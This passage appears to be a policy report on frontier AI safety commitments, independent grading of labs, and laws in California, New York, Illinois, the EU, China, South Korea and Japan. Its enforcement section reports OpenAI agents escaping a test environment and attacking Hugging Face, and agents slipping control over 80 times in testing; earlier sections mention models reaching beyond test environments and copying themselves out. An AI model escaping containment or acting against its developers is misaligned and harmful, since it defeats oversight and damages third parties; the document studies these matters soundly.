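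METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published frameworks and lists what most of them share. They set capability thresholds and the security for model weights and release safeguards that each threshold requires. They state the conditions for halting a release or halting development, how often the company will test its models, and how hard testers will try to bring out a model's full abilities. They also cover internal accountability and how the company will revise the framework. Most of these parts require only money and staff time. Halting could make a company fall behind its competitors, and the company can remove the halting conditions by revising the framework.

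### The White House Accord and its first deadlines

The signers of the September 2026 Accord endorsed layers of supervision inside each company, but the reported terms contain no thresholds and no condition for stopping. In the wording quoted by Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company should run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all these people and ensure that the company deals with the problems.

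Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links the clause about computer systems to earlier disclosures by three of the signers, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, that their models had reached beyond their test environments.

Banks organise their risk controls in a similar way, but bank auditors follow common standards and bank supervisors can demand the auditors' findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord's signers named no common auditor or testing method. They left standards to future meetings.

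As Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump called the result "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters that it was only "a start".

The missing dates came on 3 December 2026, when the six companies met officials of the Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took part in its place. The White House published its statement on X that evening, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out the deadlines in it:

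| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

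All five concern setting things up. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies must also hire auditors a month before they need any standards for the auditors to apply, which is an odd order. Those standards are internal, so each company can write its own. In the statement CNA quotes, the companies promise that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet, so a company that misses the date can say it tried. By February 2027, an outsider could know that a company has a team, an auditor and a committee without knowing anything about what they found.

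### What outsiders could confirm at the end of 2024

The most careful test of these promises covers the oldest set, the eight White House commitments. Wang and colleagues turned them into 30 yes/no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For each of the 16 companies, they looked only at evidence the company itself had published up to 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two authors separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 (about 76 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest.

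The mean score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3 per cent. The averages varied about as widely from one commitment to another:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
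| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17 per cent for the security of model weights, while its results section gives 22.9. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which has all three points in the score tables but is listed in the text among the companies with none. Weight security is the weakest area with either figure, and the overall mean changes by less than one percentage point.

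The companies' best result overstates their performance, because half of them made no audio or image models and received the points despite having nothing to mark. Without the four indicators for marking, the mean score on the remaining 26 is about 47 per cent.

Wang and colleagues awarded a point only when a company's own publications showed that it had taken the action being scored. They gave zero for missing evidence as well as weak evidence, so a zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and some may have kept other promises without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues argue that it is fair to judge companies on what they disclosed, because the companies made high-profile promises in public and said they favoured transparency. They add that a company controls its own score, since it can raise it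 by publishing more.

The rule is harshest on weight security, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief. Still, at least one company satisfied each of the three security indicators, so some disclosure is possible. The 53.3 per cent is best read as the share of promises that companies had shown they were keeping.

The scores can also be too generous. The commitment to "protect children" was so vague that the scorers gave credit for any constructive step. Meta earned the point for its work with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies applied even looser standards to themselves. Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by making material about its models public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not say whether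 the scheme covered its AI systems.

It is even harder to tell whether the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6, although both groups were scored more than 15 months after signing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, signing gave the public some information about a company, but the promise itself may have had little effect.

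### The grades of 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and broader, since it covers companies' safety practices whether or not they had promised them. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew, using fixed standards, so every company could in principle have earned an A. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area scores, counting an A as 4.0 and a C as 2.0.

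| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

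Four of the eight companies in the previous edition got lower grades this time, and only Meta improved. No company scored above a D+ in what the institute calls existential safety, meaning preparation for extreme risks from future systems.

These grades depend a good deal on who awarded them. Each reviewer decided how much each indicator mattered, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far they disagreed. The institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and it doesn't assess weight security because companies disclose too little about it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* adds that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalises companies that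 release their weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls. The ranking is more reliable than the grades, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also led the 2024 scores, with Meta some way behind, when a different team used a different method.

Some of the findings hardly depend on the graders' standards. Z.ai and Mistral had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework. In the summer of 2026, Z.ai still had none, and the reviewers were still urging Mistral to publish a full one. These are among the clearest cases of unkept AI safety promises because the companies had promised a specific document by a specific date.

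Companies with frameworks did better, but the reviewers found that their rules often fail to ensure that crossing a threshold leads to the required action. Some thresholds have no numbers. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a release without the executives' consent. xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

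### How promises weaken

The reviewers' most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came near a danger threshold. Anthropic had the strongest pledge and explained openly why it gave it up. Under its original policy, it would stop training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now separates the steps it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It says it would delay development if it believed it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

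Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped in 2023, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness. A single company might be unable to provide some of the highest safeguards, such as protecting model weights from a determined foreign state. Above all, Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models.

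A lab in an assurance game reasons this way when it doubts that its rivals will keep their safeguards, because it then gains nothing by keeping its own. The reasoning is coherent, and publicly rewriting a pledge does less damage than quietly ignoring it. But the old pledge was a credible signal only because it applied even when rivals pressed on. Anthropic withdrew it in exactly the situation an unconditional pledge is meant for, which gives people reason to consider that when they judge its next unconditional promise.

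Other developers have also tied their restraint to their competitors' behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. The Future of Life Institute points out that several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would first have to agree to stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms, and that no company offered to go first. The proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A conditional promise of this kind is reasonable if someone can verify that the condition holds, but until then it does not bind the companies.

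Companies can also weaken a promise by how they interpret it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required models at that level to have safeguards against acting contrary to their developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released this one without them. If so, OpenAI also broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined strong hacking ability with the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests gave no sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had the second ability, and that it was confident it had complied with the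 law. Critics answered that the text was clear enough, and that OpenAI should have changed it before the release if it meant something else.

Whoever is right about the wording, OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged its own compliance. Before SB 53, the dispute could have ended with OpenAI's own judgment, but the law gives the state a reason to form its own view.

Commercial pressure explains much of the drift. In its leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public, which Basu describes, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above 2 trillion dollars while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers objected that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also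 cited the February change. The Next Web and the Center reported that more than 1,000 people signed within a week, from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. Anthropic has long answered such criticism by arguing that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have cautious developers at the frontier. The statement is not wholly independent of the index, since one prominent signer, Max Tegmark, chairs the Future of Life Institute. It is consistent with the index, in which the best of the nine companies earned a C+.

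Anthropic also kept a promise when it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and forfeited the contract. The refusal is a stronger signal than anything in the Accord, because a company that did not care about those limits would have taken the money. However, the Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses, and that between 2024 and 2026 they gradually moved to seeking defence partnerships. The two limits Anthropic kept were narrow, and keeping them put less at risk than keeping the pause pledge, which might have lost it its position among the leading labs.

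### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Industries with much longer histories of self-regulation have made similar promises. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared new regulation, and their trade association required its members to join a programme called Responsible Care and promise to follow its codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. In the programme's early years, the association did not require outside checks or punish members that lagged behind.

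Andrew King and Michael Lenox measured the results in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions that federal law requires individual plants to report, from 1987 to 1996, and compared plants of similar size in the same line of business. The companies that joined were dirtier for their sectors than those that stayed out, and they improved more slowly after the programme began. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the group's reputation without doing the work.

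The early AI signers look better than that, since they scored higher than the companies that joined later. But King and Lenox had comparable numbers that the law forced members and non-members alike to publish, so they did not depend on what companies chose to say about themselves. No such numbers exist yet for how safely labs train their models, so an AI version of Responsible Care could fail for years before anyone could prove it.

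The American nuclear industry responded better to a similar scare. In 1979, months after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspectors, together with staff on loan from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO does not publish the grades, but chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer takes the results into account. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the system *Hostages of Each Other* because operators believed that one more serious accident anywhere could destroy the whole industry.

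That shared fear was not always enough to make peer pressure work without government action. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticisms of the company's management to the board, and the top executives soon left.

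Frontier labs share some of that exposure, since a disaster at one could bring harsh rules for all. But inspecting one another would be harder for them. Most nuclear operators in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so a utility lost no customers by showing a neighbour how it ran its reactor. AI companies compete for the same customers, and an inspector on loan from a rival would see trade secrets.

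A common criticism of the Accord is that companies need not publish their auditors' findings. INPO's grades are also secret, but they work because an operator's peers and insurer see them and can penalize a bad operator, backed by a regulator. Under the reported terms of the Accord, an auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and no one else is entitled to see them.

### What makes a promise hold

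Companies are more likely to keep a promise if outsiders can tell whether they have broken it. Outsiders can check the Seoul promise to publish a framework, but not a promise to "protect children". Wang and colleagues recommend that each promise state its goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They also advise fitting promises to the company, because a firm that trains no models has no weights to guard. In the 2024 White House commitments on sexual images made without consent, for example, Meta and Microsoft took on different duties to match the platforms they run. To make checking easier, Anthropic keeps a web page that lists every commitment it has made and what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues cite the page as a model, though they do not vouch for its claims. They suggest that signers publish a progress report six months after making a promise. For the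 Accord, that would have meant a report by the end of March 2027.

Someone outside the company also needs to see the evidence and be able to act on it. The auditors due by 31 December would matter much more if their findings also went to an insurer, a regulator or the other signers. The companies could agree to this at a regular meeting without waiting for a law.

It should also be hard for a company to change the promise once keeping it becomes burdensome. Every framework allows revision, and needs to, because tests and models keep changing. But a company could promise to give several months' notice before loosening its framework, and never to apply the looser version to a model it is already testing. If OpenAI had made that promise, it could not have decided what its safeguards meant as it was releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic could still have dropped its pause pledge, but rivals, customers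 and lawmakers would have had time to respond first.

Finally, a pledge that binds only one lab is hardest to keep when its rivals are moving fastest, which is the reason Anthropic gave for abandoning its own. The Accord reduces this problem because six companies accepted the same duties with the same dates, so none of them falls behind the other five by complying. How much this helps depends on which companies stayed out. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed, although both scored well above average on the 2023 promises, and neither has any Chinese developer.

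## What do the laws require of frontier developers?

Like the White House Accord, American state laws on frontier models leave companies to write their own safety rules, but the state can fine a developer that breaks the rules it has published. The European Union and China give officials more say over the models themselves.

### How California arrived at SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener's first attempt at a frontier law, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than 100 million dollars to train. It would have required their developers to be able to shut them down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The fine for a first violation that caused harm could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computation used in training, and the fine for later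 ones 30 per cent.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models although smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. Those objections probably mattered more than his veto message suggests, because SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but imposes lighter duties.

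They became lighter still on the way through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) approved one version by 10 votes to none, then listed the ways in which later amendments had narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns:

| Provision | Earlier version | Version that became law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Yearly revenue at which the heavier duties begin | 100 million dollars | 500 million dollars |
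| Maximum penalty | 10 million dollars | 1 million dollars |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) likewise attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. Anthropic supported the bill. The committee listed two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as still opposed, but warned that some groups might not have had time to reconsider after the last changes.

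### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and has two tiers. In the lower tier, any company that has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. This is little more than a product page would contain.

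Developers with yearly revenue above 500 million dollars must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks of models that it runs only internally. The company must review the framework every year. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

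These duties concern catastrophic risk, which the statute defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

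The state receives some information that the public does not. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The office also takes reports of critical safety incidents. Companies may redact parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the nature of each redaction and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

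SB 53 bars companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless made in good faith and reasonable at the time. It also protects employees who report dangers, but only if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, and large developers must give them an anonymous channel and monthly updates on what the company has done. These employees can sue if the company retaliates, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

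*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments that narrowed the group of employees SB 53 protects. The gap is smaller than the title suggests, because older California law protects every employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a breach of any statute, including SB 53, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff published by METR. An engineer outside the risk team who reports something dangerous but legal is still unprotected. This situation may be common, since SB 53 makes few dangerous things illegal.

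Only the attorney general can sue for a breach, and the maximum penalty is 1 million dollars per violation.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that version would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks and required them to report safety incidents to the public. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act drops the bar on releases and follows California's approach, with the same revenue threshold for large developers. Its maximum fines are 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original maximums.

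New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen emphasize that, compared with California's law, it requires companies to report incidents much sooner and to write more detailed frameworks. New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services where officials' main job will be to oversee the developers.

Illinois went furthest with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its important duties begin a year later. Large developers will then have to publish a framework much like California's and pay for a yearly audit by an independent body. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest, according to the National Law Review. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary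 and a redacted version and send both to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

The auditor judges whether the company has substantially complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. Complying with the act mostly means following the company's own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could get a clean audit. The audit would still catch a company that ignored its own good framework, which is the failure outsiders have found hardest to see.

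Illinois's fines match New York's, and only the attorney general can seek them, through the courts. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement naming their owners and regulatory contacts before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. The agency can charge $1,000 a day for a missing statement, a small sum for a large developer.

Other states may pass similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside these three laws and describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks.

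### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Since 2 August 2025, developers that place new models on the European market have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If a model poses what the act calls systemic risk, its developer must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses systemic risk, although a developer can ask for an exemption.

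These duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. Signing is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it has to show the AI Office in other ways that it complies. Kodama and Chen note that the office may ask companies that don't sign for more information.

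The code is more specific than the American laws. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), offensive hacking, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. A company's security must at least withstand insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out, and outside attackers who do not work for a state. Independent evaluators must test each new model, unless it counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. The code recommends giving them at least 20 working days with the model, and they may need access to a version without its usual safeguards.

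In the EU, signatories give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework and need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to reduce systemic risk. California relies more on the public to spot a weak framework, while the EU relies on specialist officials.

Those officials gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or take it off the market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

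### China, South Korea and Japan

China's binding rules concern services more than models. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to companies that offer generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file it with the authorities before launch. The Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, had recorded 302 such services by the end of 2024.

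A technical standard specifies what the assessment must include. Under the 2024 version, which became the basis for a national standard in November 2025, a company tests its model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. It also samples at least 4,000 items of training data, of which at least 96 per cent must pass. The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, from political content and discrimination to infringements of privacy and copyright. A Chinese developer must therefore meet numerical thresholds it did not set, which no American law requires. But the tests mostly concern what a chatbot says, and they would reveal little about whether a model could escape from a test network. China's guidance on loss of control and weapons is largely voluntary.

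China's regulator can suspend a service, and other Chinese laws provide for fines. It also enforces on a scale that Western regulators have not attempted. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign, it reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products for offences such as operating without the required filing. Most were small apps, not frontier systems.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to models that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and meet further criteria. Developers must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, maintain a system for managing them, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The largest fine is 30 million won, about 20,000 dollars, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

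Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, asks businesses to cooperate with government policy but imposes no fines. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give guidance, so in practice the law depends on companies' reluctance to defy officials.

| Law | Who has the main safety duties | Check from outside the company | Largest fine | In force |
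|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations and 500 million dollars in revenue | None required | 1 million dollars per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California | State office, no required audit | 1 million dollars, then 3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois, Safety Measures Act | Much as in California | Yearly independent audit | 1 million dollars, then 3 million | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
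| EU, AI Act | Over 10^25 operations | AI Office, and outside evaluators under the code | 3 per cent of turnover or 15 million euros | August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| China, Interim Measures | Public generative services | Filing with the regulator before launch | Set by other laws, plus suspension | August 2023 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations, plus other criteria | Reports to a ministry | About 20,000 dollars | January 2026, fines deferred |
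| Japan, AI Promotion Act | All AI businesses, in general terms | Government inquiries | None | September 2025 |

### Holding a company to its own text

The American laws all require a company to write and publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, and they legally bind the company to follow it. If the framework says the company will not release a model above a certain threshold until particular safeguards are in place, releasing it without them is a violation, whereas before 2026 it would only have been a broken promise. Legislatures did not need to know which safeguards work, and companies can improve their methods without waiting for a new law.

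The weakness is that each precise promise gives a company another way to break the law. Suppose one company promises to have two outside laboratories test every new model for help with biological weapons, and another promises testing "appropriate to the risk". The attorney general could quickly establish whether the first had kept its word, while the second could defend almost any testing decision. A careful company may therefore take on more legal risk than a careless one, and lawyers will advise both to be vague. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI argued that its framework's wording was ambiguous, shows how much room for dispute loose wording can leave.

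A company can also keep its bolder promises out of the framework the law requires. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary text. Two months later it dropped a pledge to stop training, which was in the voluntary policy. Even if the pledge had been in the legal framework, SB 53 would have let Anthropic delete it, as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days after the change.

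One of the early choices raised in the Carnegie study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues is how detailed a framework should be. More detail makes frameworks easier to check and compare, but it can also help thieves and commit a company to tests that no longer measure anything useful. In the EU, the full text goes to officials who keep it confidential, which eases this conflict. California could partly do the same without a new law, because companies already have to keep their unredacted documents.

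Someone competent then has to read them, but SB 53 does little to provide for verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

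Few people can do this work, and the companies want to hire them too. Of the Carnegie study's contributors, one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and another OpenAI. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws meant to increase the supply of independent assessors. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. These laws should make credible audits easier to buy, but SB 53 still does not require developers to have one.

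### What a million-dollar fine means

A developer with yearly revenue of 10 billion dollars takes in 1 million dollars about every 53 minutes. The largest EU fine for the same company would be 300 million dollars, or 11 days of revenue, while the largest South Korean fine would equal about one minute of revenue.

Deterrence depends on the expected penalty. Suppose that a safeguard this developer has promised would delay a release by a month and cost it 1 per cent of its yearly revenue, or 100 million dollars. If the chance of paying a fine of 1 million dollars is one in ten, the expected penalty is 100,000 dollars, a thousandth of what the developer would save by skipping the safeguard. At the same odds, the expected penalty from the largest EU fine is 30 million dollars. That is still less than the cost of the delay, although the Commission could also take the model off the market, which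 might cost far more.

The American figure could grow if a court counted many violations. No court has yet decided how to count them under SB 53, so a company that runs an unsafe test every day for three months might have committed one violation or about ninety.

A breach also harms a company beyond the fine. Customers, insurers and investors learn that the state found the company did not follow its own safety rules, and people injured by a model could cite that finding in an ordinary negligence suit. This matters most to companies that sell themselves as careful. The law therefore puts less pressure on companies without that reputation, even though they need it more.

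### Enforcement so far

The most prominent American case against a frontier developer does not rely on SB 53's penalties. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running on experimental models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

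The suit alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about the safety of its testing, and that its conduct was a public nuisance. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its internal policies, and that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. If those policies were part of its published framework, SB 53 would allow a fine for not following them. SB 53 also requires the framework to cover models used only inside the company.

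The state has not publicly explained why it chose the older laws, but they have practical advantages. They do not require proof that anyone risked 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. They also let a judge order OpenAI to change its testing and give up profits, whereas SB 53's penalty clause offers only fines. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If the court counted 80 violations, each of the two named defendants would owe $200,000. But California courts have often counted one violation for each person deceived, and a million misled users would raise the penalty to $2.5 billion per defendant.

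No court has ruled on the claims. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised tighter controls and more isolated test environments. When OpenAI received the subpoena, it said it looked forward to working with the attorney general's office. According to the complaint, OpenAI then handed over mostly public material and redacted summaries.

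The figure of 80 is awkward for SB 53 as well as for OpenAI. The law's main purpose is to generate evidence about risk, and it had been in force for more than six months when the attack occurred, but the public learned the number through a lawsuit. OpenAI may have told the Office of Emergency Services more in confidence, or it may not have had to, since the reporting duty covers few events in which nobody is hurt. The office must send the legislature its first yearly report, with anonymized totals, by 1 January 2027.

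On 27 October 2026, a California Assembly committee held an oversight hearing on the results of SB 53 and questioned executives about cases in which their companies had lost control of AI agents. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unacceptable to release such models and then "accept the consequences", and promised a comprehensive package of bills in the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Eight months earlier, Wiener had said it was too soon to judge the law.

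There is even less to judge elsewhere, because New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force, South Korea has deferred its fines, and the Commission has had its powers for only four months.

### Too weak, or too heavy?

The governor who signed SB 53 has said that it "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. Critics who consider the law too weak object mainly that it sets no minimum standard. A company can publish a poor framework, follow it and release a dangerous model without breaking SB 53, and no official has the authority to stop the release.

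Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* points out that much of SB 53 turns into law what the major companies already say they do. Critics can cite this as evidence that the law asks for too little, or that it adds paperwork for no benefit. But it also means that a careful company no longer has to worry that a Californian rival will drop the same practices without penalty. In an assurance game, where each company prefers to be careful as long as the others are, this helps even if the fine is small.

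Opponents of the laws argue that compliance could be expensive and that publishing detailed reports could expose trade secrets and security weaknesses, as in R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*. The cost argument is weak for SB 53 because the heavier duties fall on a few companies with revenue above 500 million dollars, most of which already published frameworks and model reports. The risk of exposing secrets is more serious, but the law allows redactions.

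The case against Illinois's audits is stronger. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objects that nobody licenses or certifies auditors of frontier models, and that there are no recognised standards for their work. An audit without standards could be expensive and give people false reassurance. But the delay until 2028 leaves time to develop standards, and the Accord's auditors will get some practice before then.

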